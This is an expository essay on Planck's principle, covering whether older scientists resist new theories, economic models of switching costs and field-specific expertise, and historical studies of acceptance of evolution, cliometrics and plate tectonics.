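# Career Stage, Sunk Expertise and Scientists' Willingness to Change Fields

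## Planck's remark and the questions it raises

Planck's principle is the claim that a new theory wins because its opponents die and people raised on it replace them, not because the opponents are persuaded. It is named after Max Planck (1858–1947), the German physicist whose work on radiation in 1900 began quantum theory. Since the 1970s, historians, sociologists and economists have tested the claim on cases ranging from Darwin's theory of evolution to continental drift. Recently, people who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend, have applied it to their own young field, whose direction was largely set by a small group of early specialists.

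### What Planck wrote

Planck made the remark at least twice. The better-known version is in his essay *A Scientific Autobiography*, which appeared in English in 1950, after his death. He wrote there that a new scientific truth "does not triumph by convincing its opponents" but because they eventually die and a generation grows up that already knows it.

Planck gave the longer, older version in Berlin on 17 February 1933, in a lecture to the Association of German Engineers. The German text is in his *Vorträge und Erinnerungen* (1949), and an English translation is in *The Philosophy of Physics*. He told the engineers that an important innovation seldom makes headway by converting its opponents: "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul" (in the New Testament, Saul persecutes Christians before becoming an apostle). Instead, he said, the opponents gradually die out, and the young know the idea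 from the start. Writers often place this wording in the autobiography too, as Bryan Kam did in Clerestory's *Walking the Planck* (2020).

Both versions are milder than their reputation. The longer one uses "rarely" twice. The German of the shorter one includes the verb *pflegt* ("tends to"), so Planck was describing a tendency, but the English translation printed beneath it in Today in Science History's *Max Planck Quotes on Truth* omits the verb. Planck also never wrote that science advances one funeral at a time. Garson O'Toole (2017), in *Adage*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced that line to the economist Paul Samuelson, who used it in 1975 and credited Planck. In a textbook passage the following year on how Keynes's economics became conventional, Samuelson wrote that science progresses "funeral by funeral".

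The historian Thomas Kuhn quoted Planck in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) to support the view that logic and neutral observation cannot force a scientist from one paradigm to the next. In 1970, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend also used the remark to argue that scientific revolutions do not spread through facts alone.

### The dispute over heat

Planck was referring to a dispute over thermodynamics. Most physicists of the 1870s thought heat flowed from a hot body to a cold one in the same way that a weight sinks from a higher place to a lower one. Planck disagreed. A falling weight can lift another weight, and in the ideal case the process can be fully reversed, but heat that has flowed from a hot body to a cold one cannot be returned without leaving some other change behind. Planck called such a process "natural"; the usual word now is "irreversible". In his doctoral thesis,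 which he finished at Munich in 1879 aged 21, he argued that every natural process increases the total entropy of the bodies involved. The physicist Rudolf Clausius had introduced entropy, and Planck interpreted it as a measure of how strongly nature "prefers" the final state to the initial one.

According to Planck, the thesis had no effect. His Munich professors did not understand it. Hermann von Helmholtz, the leading physicist in Berlin, probably never read it. Helmholtz's colleague Gustav Kirchhoff did read it but disapproved, arguing that entropy can be measured only through reversible processes and so must not be applied to irreversible ones. Clausius did not answer Planck's letters and was out when Planck called on him in Bonn. The American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs had also obtained many of Planck's later results before him, in a more general form, so part of the neglect Planck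 experienced had nothing to do with stubborn elders.

Open opposition came from the energetics school, led by the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, Georg Helm and the physicist-philosopher Ernst Mach. They based their second law on an analogy between flowing heat and a sinking weight, which made irreversibility unnecessary. Planck argued against them but, as he remembered it, without success. Ludwig Boltzmann's atomic theory settled the matter. Boltzmann found a function of the state of a gas that always decreases with time, and whose negative behaves like entropy. On this picture, heat flow resembles two powders mixing in a shaken jar, which do not separate again however long the shaking continues. Planck's view of heat had won, and he concluded that his own part had been "entirely superfluous".

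This episode illustrates Planck's principle rather poorly, as the sociologist Peter Messeri pointed out in 1988. Ostwald was only five years older than Planck, and Boltzmann, the ally who changed opinion, was fourteen years older. (Mach, who was twenty years older, fits the remark better.) Messeri put the whole delay at not much more than ten years, but the figure depends on the starting point, and Planck gives few dates. The delay is seventeen years if counted from Planck's thesis to his 1896 paper attacking energetics, and about ten if counted from his entropy papers of the late 1880s. Both periods are much shorter than a working life, and Ostwald, Helm and Mach were all still alive in 1900. Ostwald accepted the reality of atoms by 1909 and lived until 1932.

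Planck himself also changed sides. In the 1890s he was, in his own words, "to a certain extent even hostile" to atomic theory. He objected that Boltzmann treated the growth of entropy as a matter of probability, which allows exceptions, while he held it to be as strict a law as the conservation of energy. He approved a paper by his pupil Ernst Zermelo that attacked a gap in Boltzmann's proof. Then in 1900, when he was 42, he needed a physical meaning for his new radiation formula and found one by adopting Boltzmann's link between entropy and probability. Boltzmann, who had been sarcastic about Planck for years, became friendlier when he heard.

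Planck's arguments may not have failed as badly as he thought. Albert Einstein wrote in *Max Planck as Scientist* that the 1896 paper "undoubtedly" had a significant influence on people working in the area. The reception of quantum theory is further evidence. Planck presented his radiation formula to the Berlin Physical Society on 19 October 1900, and his colleague Heinrich Rubens checked it against measurements that night and reported agreement the next morning. The full theory took longer to be accepted, though the philosopher Michael Polanyi, whom Kam quotes, put the time at eleven years. In *Planck's Cynical View Of Scientific Change*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier (2014) cites the historian Bernard Cohen as saying that Planck convinced most of his peers, and not only the next generation.

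The heat episode does illustrate the importance of a scientist's standing, which is only loosely related to age. In the 1933 lecture Planck complained that physicists ignored him because his voice was not powerful enough, and that men with the authority of Ostwald, Helm and Mach were "simply above argument".

### Three questions in one remark

People who cite Planck usually have at least one of these in mind, and often slide between them:

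1. Do older scientists accept a new theory later than younger ones do?
2. Do scientists change their own research topic less as they get older?
3. Does the presence of a leading scientist keep other people out of a field?

Each question needs its own evidence. To study acceptance, researchers need the date on which each scientist first endorsed or used the theory in print. To study topic change, they compare a scientist's new papers with that scientist's old ones. To study entry, they count the other scientists who come into the field, and the leading scientist's opinions may not matter at all.

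An *incumbent* is a scientist already established in a field when a new approach arrives. An *outsider* is someone of any age entering a field in which they have published little or nothing. A 55-year-old physicist who publishes a first paper on the brain, for example, is an outsider to neuroscience. A *star scientist* is a researcher in the top few percent of a field by citations, funding or honours. *Career age* is the number of years since a scientist's first publication or degree. When Planck adopted Boltzmann's method, he was 42 and his career age, counted from his doctorate, was 21.

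Planck's life shows that a scientist can accept a new idea without changing research topic. After 1900 he spent years trying to fit the quantum into classical physics, failed, and concluded that atomic problems needed "totally new methods of analysis and reasoning". He accepted this completely but took no active part in developing those methods, which were mostly the work of Niels Bohr and Erwin Schrödinger.

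Planck's early career also shows how a scientist's death can aid entry by freeing a post. He submitted an essay for a Göttingen prize to be awarded in 1887 and won second prize, with no first prize awarded. The judges objected to his remarks on a law of Wilhelm Weber's. Weber was Göttingen's own professor of physics and was in a running dispute with Helmholtz. Planck had sided with Helmholtz, and believed this was why he did not win first prize, but it also earned him goodwill in Berlin. When Kirchhoff died, the Berlin faculty recommended Planck for the vacant post, which he took up in 1889.

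An invented case separates the three questions more clearly. Suppose a biologist called Keller has led the study of one family of bacterial toxins for thirty years. A new account of how the toxins get into cells contradicts hers. Keller checks it against her own data and within a year says in print that she was wrong, accepting the new account sooner than most of her students do. She goes on studying the same toxins, though, because her freezers are full of them and nobody knows them better. Newcomers also stay out of the field. A young biologist with a good idea about toxins expects Keller to reach the result first and Keller's former students to referee the paper, and so picks another subject.

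Keller supported the new theory. Many newcomers entered the field after Keller's death, which could be mistaken for a confirmation of Planck's remark, but Planck was describing the deaths of a new theory's opponents.

Suppose the same field had a different elder, Brandt, who loudly rejects the new theory until he dies but awards no grants and edits no journal. Newcomers ignore him, and within five years the field is crowded. A survey of opinions would find exactly the kind of holdout Planck described, but a count of entrants would show nothing unusual.

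This is why two well-known findings seem to conflict but need not. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied entry into fields. They found that newcomers moved into the fields of 452 life scientists after those scientists died unexpectedly, as Physics World's *Science flourishes when leading researchers die* reported. Messeri instead studied acceptance of a new theory, and found that the first geologists to adopt plate tectonics were older than those who held back.

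### Why age is hard to isolate

Suppose one settles on the question about acceptance and finds that older scientists do come round later. It is still not clear that age is the cause, because three things move together: a scientist's career age, the year they started (their cohort), and the calendar year in which someone observes them (the period). Any two of them fix the third:

career age = calendar year − starting year

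Two hypothetical scientists, Ana and Ben, encounter a new theory in 1990. Ana started her career in 1960 and takes six years to accept it, while Ben started in 1980 and takes two. Ana may be slower because thirty years of work have set her habits, or because her teachers in the 1960s taught her something the theory contradicts. If her training is the reason, she would have been just as slow at 35. Data from a single year fit both explanations equally well, because everyone thirty years into a career in 1990 started in 1960.

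Following people over time helps less than one would hope. Suppose another new theory comes along in 2010, when Ben's career age is also thirty, and he takes six years to accept it. That looks like an effect of ageing, but the 2010 theory may have been harder to believe or had weaker evidence at first, in which case everyone would have been slower to accept it.

The trouble is algebraic, so more data of the same sort will not cure it. Write the delay as a sum of three straight-line effects:

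delay = *a* × career age + *b* × starting year + *c* × calendar year

Career age plus starting year minus calendar year is always zero. So one can add any number *k* to the yearly effects of career age and starting year, subtract *k* from the yearly effect of calendar year, and get the same predicted delay for every scientist in every year. Depending on *k*, ageing explains everything or nothing. To choose a value, a researcher needs either an outside assumption, such as that the calendar year has no effect of its own, or an event such as a sudden death, which affects some fields but not others at the same moment.

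Planck's remark is mostly about cohorts rather than ageing. On his account, the young accept a new idea because they meet it at the beginning of their training, and he says nothing about people becoming more resistant to new ideas as they age. In 1933 he accordingly drew a practical lesson about schools, calling their teaching one of the most important conditions of progress. If ageing caused the resistance, better schools would not help much, because well-taught people would also become resistant as they grew older. Planck added that teaching relativity or quantum theory in intermediate schools would be extremely dangerous, since pupils could not yet grasp them properly.

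Scientists also do not leave science at random, so willingness to change topic can seem to shift with age even if no individual's willingness changes. Suppose a hundred scientists start together, fifty willing to change topic and fifty not. Over twenty years their original topic declines, and five of the willing leave, along with twenty-five of the unwilling, who can no longer get grants. Of the seventy who remain, forty-five are willing, or 64 percent. Comparing them with a new cohort that is half willing would suggest that scientists become more flexible with age. If changing topic is instead what ruins careers, and the losses are reversed, only 36 percent of those who remain are willing, and scientists seem to grow more rigid.

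Eminence is similarly hard to separate from age. Citations, grants and honours take years to accumulate, so star scientists are mostly old, and a finding about stars can be mistaken for one about older scientists, or the reverse. Mach was twenty years older than Planck and far more famous, and we cannot tell from the energetics dispute alone whether his age or his fame made him so hard to argue with.

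## Why expertise can keep a scientist in a field

Planck blamed his elders' slowness to accept new ideas on their training and on an authority that let them disregard arguments. Economists have a more charitable explanation, in which an expert who stays in a field may have correctly judged that moving isn't worthwhile. Scientists who change fields produce less for a few years, and those close to retirement may never make up the loss.

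### Sunk costs and switching costs

A *sunk cost* is time or money already spent that cannot be recovered. A *switching cost* is what a scientist would lose or spend by moving to another field, such as output lost while retraining. Switching costs should affect the choice because a scientist incurs them only by moving, whereas sunk costs should not, since they are the same whatever the scientist does next.

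People confuse sunk years with expertise because the same work produces both. Suppose two crystallographers are equally good at solving protein structures, but Hana took fifteen years to get that good and Piet took five. Hana's fifteen years are sunk because she cannot get them back. Her skill is *field-specific expertise*, meaning skill and knowledge that raise a scientist's output much more in one field than elsewhere, and it will keep helping her publish for as long as she stays. Piet's skill helps him just as much. If they have the same prospects elsewhere and the same number of years left, they face the same choice, and if Hana is more reluctant than Piet to leave crystallography, her fifteen years are influencing her when they should not.

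The rule for a scientist who cares only about output is to move if

*N*₁ + *dN*₂ + *d*²*N*₃ + … > *O*₁ + *dO*₂ + *d*²*O*₃ + …

where *N* is yearly output in the new field, *O* is yearly output in the old one, and both sums run over the years left before retirement. The discount factor *d* is the present worth of a unit of output that arrives next year. Past years appear nowhere in the formula.

### When moving pays

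For now, *d* is 1, so a unit of output counts the same whenever it comes. Ruiz and Lind each produce 10 units a year in the same field. A new field opens. Anyone who moves into it produces 4 units a year during three years of retraining and 14 a year after that. Ruiz has 20 years left before retirement and Lind has 6.

In this example, a scientist who changes fields produces 6 fewer units a year than one who stays for the first three years, a total loss of 18, and 4 more a year after that. Catching up takes 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 years, so moving increases total output only for someone with more than 7.5 years left. Ruiz, who has 20 years left, would produce 200 units by staying and 250 by moving, so she should move. Lind, who has 6 years left, would produce 60 by staying and 54 by moving, so he should stay. Neither choice is biased, and the two may agree completely about how good the new field is.

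Okafor, who has just finished her doctorate, knows neither field. She must train for three years at 4 units a year whichever field she chooses, so she gives up nothing by choosing the new one and does so at once. The young enter the new field first, the middle-aged follow and the oldest stay behind, which looks a lot like Planck's principle.

The result depends on how much the new field yields. If it yields 20 units a year instead of 14, a mover makes up the lost output at 10 units a year and breaks even after 3 + 1.8 = 4.8 years. Lind should then move as well, since he would produce 72 units instead of 60.

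Whether a scientist moves also depends on how the lean years affect his job. Suppose the yield is again 14, but Lind has a permanent post, so each unit he loses while retraining hurts him only half as much. His shortfall then feels like 9 units instead of 18, and he breaks even after 3 + 9 ÷ 4 = 5.25 years. He moves, although his output is still 54 units, compared with 60 if he stayed.

Ruiz's contract comes up for renewal after three years, and she could lose her job if she has published too little. If she changes fields and keeps her job, she produces 12 units while retraining and 238 afterwards. If she loses the job, she produces only the 12. Staying gives her a safe 200, so she should stay if moving carries more than about a 21 percent chance of dismissal. In that case the older scientist moves and the younger one stays, the opposite of what Planck described. Older scientists have less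 time to recover from a loss, but they often have the job security to bear one, and theory alone cannot show which effect is larger.

Scientists also don't know in advance what a new field will yield. *When to Switch to a New Technology* (1993), a Bell Labs paper, analyzes the same problem for a firm whose current technique has a known, constant cost. A new technique costs more at first and less with experience, but the firm does not know how steep that learning curve will be, so it weighs an immediate loss against an uncertain gain. For Ruiz, suppose the new field is equally likely to yield 20 units a year or 8, and she finds out which after retraining. The average is still 14, but if the yield is 8 she can return to her old field and produce 10. She can therefore expect 15 on average, and her break-even point falls to 6.6 years. Uncertainty makes moving more attractive, provided her old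 skills have not deteriorated.

### Skills that belong to one technology

Economists call skills *human capital*, and they call skills that work only with the technology of one period *vintage* human capital. The standard model comes from Chari and Hopenhayn's *Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and Diffusion of New Technology* (1991). In it, workers live for two periods. They learn the skills of one vintage in the first and use them as experienced workers in the second. Skilled workers are therefore spread over many vintages at any moment, and under general conditions a technology reaches its widest use only some time after it appears. So when a better scientific method takes time to be generally adopted, the delay does not prove that anyone was stubborn.

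The model also complicates Okafor's easy choice, because some young people in it still learn old technologies. *Experience vs. Obsolescence* (Kredler, 2007), which builds on the work of Chari and Hopenhayn, explains that newer vintages are more productive with the same workers, but older ones have more experienced people to work alongside. A doctoral student faces a similar trade-off when an established field has good supervisors and working equipment and a new one has hardly anyone who can teach it.

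In Kredler's model, some workers' wages fall late in their careers even though they forget nothing. They learned a skill when it was scarce and well paid, but the high pay led others to learn it too, and the growing supply lowered the pay. If science works the same way, early specialists can lose their advantage because their field's success attracts more scientists.

Most of this literature is about workers rather than scientists. In MacDonald and Weisbach's *The economics of has-beens*, older workers don't find it worthwhile to update their skills, so each advance in technology turns them into has-beens to some degree. An occupation can end up dominated by a few high-income young people, as in their example of architecture.

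How strongly expertise keeps a scientist in a field depends on how specific the skills are to that field. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar argue that economies adjust more slowly to an innovation when it needs skills very different from those used elsewhere. They expect few older workers to move in such cases, so most of the adjustment comes from young people entering. This is the kind of generational replacement Planck described, except that the older workers stay where they are because of their skills, not because they oppose the innovation.

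Vintage models imply that the young adopt new technologies first and benefit most, but Weinberg argues in *Experience and Technology Adoption* that people also gain general skill as they age, so a technology that rewards such skill may favour the experienced. In the Ruiz example, this would mean that a veteran who moves produces 8 units a year while retraining, not 4. The shortfall would then be only 6 units, and the veteran would break even after 4.5 years. This may apply to an experienced statistician who takes up a new kind of statistical model, but probably not to one who takes up cell biology.

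### Why the expert stays and the beginner leaves

Lind stays because of his age. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996) showed that expertise can have the same effect at any age in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*. In their model, people learn how best to run a technology by using it. Switching to a better one temporarily reduces their expertise, and they lose more of it when the leap is bigger.

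In an example with invented figures, a technology yields 70 units minus a penalty for its user's uncertainty about the best way to run it. The next technology up yields 1.3 times as much for the same penalty. A user who switches keeps half of the old penalty and adds 25 units for new uncertainty.

- An expert has no penalty. She earns 70 by staying and 1.3 × (70 − 25) = 58.5 by switching, so she stays.
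- A beginner has a penalty of 50. He earns 70 − 50 = 20 by staying. If he switches, his penalty is 25 + 25 = 50 again, and he earns 1.3 × 20 = 26, so he switches.

If this goes on, the expert may never improve, while the beginner keeps moving up and may eventually earn more than the expert without mastering anything. Economists call this *overtaking*.

The expert in this example considers only the present period, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Karp and Lee (2000), in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, reworked the model with firms that care about future profits. Overtaking can still occur if firms discount the future heavily, but not if they are patient enough. Patient firms will also switch at a loss, because later gains make up for it. So Jovanovic and Nyarko's model is weaker evidence than it first appears that a rational expert would never move, at least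 when the expert has a long career ahead.

The same holds for Ruiz. If she discounts at 10 percent a year, valuing a unit next year at 0.91 of a unit now, her break-even point moves from 7.5 years to a little over 10. With an endless career, moving pays only if 4*d*³ > 6(1 − *d*³), that is, if a unit three years off is worth more than 0.6 of a unit today. At discount rates above about 19 percent it is worth less than that, and she should never move. Very few people would say they discount their life's work that steeply, but a scientist whose grant runs out in two years may have to act as if she did. The firms in Karp and Lee's model also live for ever, whereas Lind will produce nothing after retirement and so has to behave much like an impatient firm.

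### The growing cost of reaching the frontier

Retraining may also be getting longer. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that innovators face a growing "burden of knowledge", with each generation having to learn more than the last before it can contribute. People respond by studying for longer or by specialising more narrowly, and then need teams to supply the range of knowledge that one person used to have. Both responses make it harder to change fields. A narrow specialist has less knowledge to carry over, and someone who started their career late has fewer years to make up for the time spent retraining. If Ruiz needed five years of retraining instead of three, her shortfall would be 30 units and her break-even point 12.5 years.

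In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, a study of machine learning researchers, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) say that scientists who abandon their expertise entirely lose credibility, and that most cannot manage the burden of retraining quickly. They therefore expect most scientists to move only partway, taking up the new approach while keeping a link to their earlier work.

### Fields that run dry

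The examples so far assume that the old field yields 10 units a year for ever. Bramoullé and Saint-Paul (2006), in *Research Cycles*, modelled what happens when fields wear out. In their model, a paper is worth this much to its author's reputation:

value = *w* − *b* ln(*n*/*n*₀) + *c* ln(*n*′/*n*)

Here *w* is the field's potential, *n* is the number of papers in it now, *n*₀ is the number every field starts with, and *n*′ is the number one period later. The *b* term makes each further paper worth less as papers accumulate. The *c* term is a citation premium, since later papers in the field cite earlier ones. Researchers divide their time between working in existing fields and inventing new ones. An hour spent inventing produces less than an hour spent on an existing field, and nobody knows a new field's potential until its first paper is written.

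Researchers work on existing fields until another paper there is worth no more than a risky attempt at a new field, and then some of them try to invent new fields. If each hour of invention leads to more than an hour of follow-up work in the next period, the follow-up work crowds out invention until the new fields are exhausted too. Bursts of invention then alternate irregularly with long stretches of work on existing fields, much like the revolutions and "normal science" in Kuhn's account.

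Everyone in this model works for a single period and nobody has field-specific expertise, so the model cannot explain why an expert stays where a beginner would leave. It does explain what eventually pushes experts out. If the yield of the old field falls by half a unit each year, the break-even point drops from 7.5 years to about 5.8, and even Lind should move, though moving beats staying by only 1.5 units.

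Bao and his co-authors argue that the value of accumulated expertise collapses when a field shifts rapidly, because journals, conferences and readers begin to reward something else. If the old field's yield fell overnight from 10 units to 5, anyone with more than about 3.3 years left in their career should move. Switching costs therefore cannot explain why an expert stays for a decade after such a collapse, unless he rates the new field much lower than others do.

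### Less flattering explanations

One alternative is the *sunk-cost fallacy*, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it. Psychologists have produced it in the laboratory many times. Hana is committing it if her fifteen years in crystallography make her more inclined to stay even though her prospects there are no better than Piet's.

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to be sure that anyone is committing the sunk cost fallacy. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it is often rational to let past spending guide a choice, because it provides information, because reversing course can damage a reputation, or because the money and time an alternative would need are already gone. A biologist may have worked on a protein for twenty years because encouraging results kept coming, in which case the twenty years are evidence that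 the protein is worth studying. The philosopher Ryan Doody defends honouring sunk costs on the grounds that people want their conduct over time to make sense to others, and dropping a project halfway can make someone look like a poor teammate.

Reputation can keep a scientist in a field even when no project is at stake. Scientists who are famous for one idea lose part of their standing if it is rejected. Suppose that Ruiz receives invitations, prizes and deference worth 3 extra units a year because of a theory she proposed, and that she would lose them by moving to a field built on its rival. Staying is now worth 13 units a year to her. If she moved, she would be 9 units a year worse off for three years and only 1 unit a year better off afterwards, so she would need 30 years to break even. This holds only if her own conduct can keep the theory respectable. If the theory will be rejected whatever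 she does, she will lose the 3 units anyway and should ignore them when deciding whether to move.

This explanation applies best to star scientists, who have the most to lose, and predicts that scientists of low standing will be more willing to leave because they risk little. But concern for reputation can also push scientists towards new fields. In the published version of their model, Bramoullé and Saint-Paul (2010) found that this concern tends to favour innovation and can even produce fads, because whoever opens a field collects citations from those who follow. The scientists in their model want credit for future papers, while Ruiz is protecting credit she already has. A scientist may have both motives, and which is stronger probably depends on how much credit they already have.

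The last alternative is habits of thought. Bao and his co-authors use the terms "cognitive lock-in" and "expertise traps" for the idea that a veteran invested in one paradigm is less likely to see merit in another. Such a person compares the two fields correctly but starts from wrong estimates. If Lind thinks the new field will yield 9 units a year when it will yield 20, he will stay no matter how many years he has left. But a veteran's doubts may also be right, since experts know of many promising ideas that came to nothing. An onlooker cannot easily tell good judgement from habit until the field has succeeded or failed.

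### What would tell the explanations apart

All of these explanations can apply at once, and each implies that someone deep in a field will often stay there. They differ in what should change a scientist's mind:

| | Fewer years left | A secure job | Deeper expertise | Money for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Switching cost** | Less willing to move | More willing, since lean years do less harm | Less willing, unless the skill transfers | Moves once the money covers the shortfall |
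| **Sunk-cost fallacy** | No effect in itself | No effect | Depends on time and money spent, not on skill | Needs more than the shortfall, and more again the more they have spent |
| **Reputation tied to an idea** | Little effect, since a name outlasts a career | Little effect, since the post protects pay but not standing | Depends on being known for the idea, not on skill | Takes the money for a new topic, but not to endorse a rival idea |
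| **Habits of thought** | No effect | No effect | Less willing, even where the skill would transfer | Moves, but brings the old way of thinking along |

Comparing older and younger scientists is a poor test of these explanations because, among people with careers of similar length, those with more years behind them have fewer ahead. A scientist who stays in his field at 60 might be unwilling to give up forty years of accumulated expertise, or he might have too little time left to recover the loss from moving. A change in the retirement age is a much better test because it changes the years ahead without changing the years behind. If Lind's university abolished compulsory retirement and he decided to work for 12 more years instead of 6, he would produce 138 units by moving and 120 by staying. The switching-cost explanation predicts that he would become more willing to move as soon as he heard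 the news, while the other explanations give him no reason to reconsider.

For depth of expertise, researchers similarly need to separate how much scientists know from how much they put into learning it. Hana and Piet are the ideal pair for this, but real pairs like them are hard to find because time spent in a field and skill at it usually increase together.

The size of the grant needed to get a scientist to change fields should measure the obstacle to moving. With a yield of 14 units, Lind loses 6 units by moving, so a grant worth 2 units a year through the three years of retraining would leave him indifferent, and a larger one should persuade him to move. If he refuses a grant worth twice that, something other than lost output is keeping him in his field.

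What scientists say in print is another clue to why they stay in an old field. A scientist who stays because of switching costs can still admit that the new field is better, as the invented biologist Keller did about her toxins, because the admission doesn't reduce her output. Explanations based on reputation and habits of thought both predict that the scientist will reject the new theory as well as decline to work on it. This test also has a weakness, because judging a new theory properly takes time, and someone with six years left may reasonably decide not to use one of them to find out whether the newcomers are right.

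## Age and the acceptance of new theories in past scientific revolutions

To find out whether older scientists accept new theories later, researchers have worked out when scientists in past revolutions first endorsed the new theory and compared the ages of early and late converts. This method can identify the scientists who accepted a theory late, but it seldom reveals their reasons for waiting.

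The last defenders of an old theory are almost bound to be old, which Messeri called "virtually a truism". Joseph Priestley opposed oxygen chemistry all his life, Louis Agassiz opposed evolution and Harold Jeffreys opposed continental drift. Once universities teach only the new theory, no young people join its opponents, and the remaining opponents age. We can't infer from their ages how other scientists came to accept the theory.

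### Darwin's contemporaries

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond studied British scientists' reactions to Darwin in *Planck's Principle* (1978). They dated acceptance from each scientist's writings and used 1869, ten years after *On the Origin of Species*, as the cutoff. The great majority of those who ever accepted evolution had done so by then, and among them, age in 1859 was unrelated to how quickly they accepted it. The small minority who held out after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than the converts.

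Planck's remark therefore describes the holdouts but not the scientists who converted. But some of the converts may never have opposed evolution. A botanist who had no opinion on species in 1859 and endorsed evolution in 1863 had no earlier view to give up. Many Victorian scientists also accepted that species evolve while doubting that natural selection was the main cause, so a study that measured acceptance of natural selection could have found many more holdouts.

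Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Walker studied the subject again in *Planck's Principle Revisited* (1995). Fischer's *Max Planck on innovation and age* reports their finding that age had no influence on whether 78 scientists accepted evolution, judging by their written opinions from 1859 to 1869. This claim is stronger than Hull's because it rules out any tendency for holdouts to be older. With only 78 people, however, an age gap of four or five years between converts and holdouts could easily be mistaken for chance.

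### Economic historians and a physicist

Diamond (1980), in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, examined the same question in economic history. Cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study the past, divided the field from about 1960. Diamond took 117 people from the membership directory of the Economic History Association, recorded their birth years, and classified each as a cliometrician or not. Younger historians were more likely to be cliometricians, a statistically significant effect, but birth year explained less than 10 percent of the variance.

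That figure, often cited against Planck, is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 65 percent of the younger half of a profession used a new method and 35 percent of the older half did, most people would call that a generational divide, yet on the ordinary measure age would explain only 9 percent of the variance. When the outcome is a yes or no, even a large difference between groups can leave most of the variation between individuals unexplained.

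The more serious weakness is that Diamond did not date anyone's acceptance. His data cover a single point in time, so they cannot separate the effect of ageing from that of having trained before cliometrics existed. They also exclude anyone who had already left the association. Cliometrics is a set of techniques as much as a theory, so a historian who lacked the mathematics could admire it and still not practise it. Diamond noted that economic theories of investment in skills seem to predict that older people will be slower to change, which is the switching-cost explanation.

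Diamond had earlier tried to test Planck's principle on economists who accepted marginal utility theory, which dates from 1871, using a list compiled by George Stigler. They were between 4 and 34 years old when the theory appeared, so the youngest had no old theory to abandon, and none had reached the age at which Planck's principle predicts resistance. Diamond called the test's value questionable. He also mentioned that an unpublished study by David Levy of the wage-push theory of inflation had results that went against the principle.

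A single well-documented case can help explain what changed a scientist's mind, which counts like these do not show. Geoffrey Gorham's *Planck's Principle and Jeans's Conversion* (1991) examines the case of the physicist James Jeans. Jeans had helped to derive the classical radiation law that Planck's quantum formula displaced, and he argued for years that Planck's formula did not describe a true equilibrium. In 1912 Henri Poincaré showed that no theory without discontinuous changes in energy could yield the formula. Jeans publicly accepted the quantum the next year, and in 1914 he wrote a report explaining it to British physicists.

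Jeans was the kind of opponent Planck said rarely converts, yet he changed his mind because of an argument. He was only in his mid-thirties, though, nineteen years younger than Planck, so his case doesn't show how a 60-year-old would have behaved.

### Plate tectonics

Messeri's *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988) is the most informative of these studies because it follows scientists year by year as opinion in their field changed.

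Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued early in the twentieth century that the continents move. Most earth scientists rejected this in the 1920s, and Americans were particularly hostile. In *Continental Drift*, Oreskes traces their hostility to commitments that young and old geologists shared. American geologists believed in weighing several hypotheses at once, and thought Wegener had settled on one too early. Their best gravity measurements relied on a model of the crust that drift seemed to contradict. They also used the present as a guide to the past, which is harder if a fossil bed may once have been in another climate.

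British geophysicists reopened the question of continental drift in the 1950s, when magnetism in old rocks suggested that India and Australia had moved. The American geologist Harry Hess then proposed that currents in the mantle pull the sea floor apart at mid-ocean ridges and drag it down at ocean trenches. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so if Hess was right, the sea floor should carry parallel stripes of rock magnetised in opposite directions. Researchers had confirmed the stripes by 1966. The physicist James Trefil writes that earth scientists then replaced the old view with the new one in less than five years.

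Messeri read the publications of 96 North American earth scientists who did relevant research in the 1960s and early 1970s. He looked for the year each one began working within the "mobilist" programme, which assumes that the crust moves sideways, instead of the "stabilist" one, which assumes that it does not. He also collected information on their training, research interests and eminence, so that he would not mistake their effects for an effect of age.

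Scientists who adopted the mobilist programme by 1963 were on average 19 years older in career age than active scientists who had not, and those who adopted it in 1964 were 23 years older than non-adopters. Once opinion began to turn in 1966, the gap narrowed and then reversed, and younger scientists converted faster.

The usual summary leaves out the reversal. Fischer, for example, writes that older geologists accepted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones. That is true only of the small number who adopted it before most of their colleagues took it seriously. An invented field of a hundred geologists, half of them senior, shows why the distinction matters:

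| | Before 1966 | 1966–67 | 1968–72 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50 senior geologists** | 8 | 14 | 18 | 10 |
| **50 junior geologists** | 2 | 30 | 15 | 3 |

Eight of the first ten adopters were senior, but by the end of 1967, 32 juniors and only 22 seniors had adopted the theory, and most of those who never adopted it were senior. The first column alone would suggest that age makes scientists bolder, while the last alone would support Planck's view that older scientists resist new theories.

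The late adopters may also have had decent reasons to wait. Xavier Le Pichon, who helped develop plate tectonics, recalls in *The "revolution" of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that the profession adopted the theory en masse before anyone had demonstrated it. A few major observations still seemed to contradict it, and its supporters set them aside until someone could explain them. A geologist who had spent years on one of those observations could reasonably have waited in 1968.

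The early part of Messeri's result is based on few people. If there were six early adopters, replacing one who had 35 years of experience with one who had 5 would lower their average career age by 5 years. That alone wouldn't remove a gap of 19 years, and the separate group who adopted drift in 1964 had a similar gap. But early adopters may have known and influenced one another, so their decisions may not have been independent. They also all worked in North America, where endorsing drift was riskier than in Britain.

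### Why the first converts might be senior

Messeri argued that endorsing a theory is risky when most of the field thinks it wrong or disreputable, because a scientist who backs it may lose grants, publications or a job. Younger scientists have more to gain from a new theory, since they will be working for longer, but they are also the most vulnerable to these losses. Senior scientists have secure posts and established names. In this *high-risk* setting, he expected most early adopters to be mid-career or senior. In a *low-risk* setting, where the theory is respectable or already has a sizeable following, he expected younger scientists to adopt it sooner than older ones.

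Job security had the same effect in the example of Ruiz and Lind, though they were choosing a research topic, not a theory. *Economics of Science* (Diamond, 2008) describes a model by the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf in which science can still progress even when scientists benefit simply from agreeing with their colleagues.

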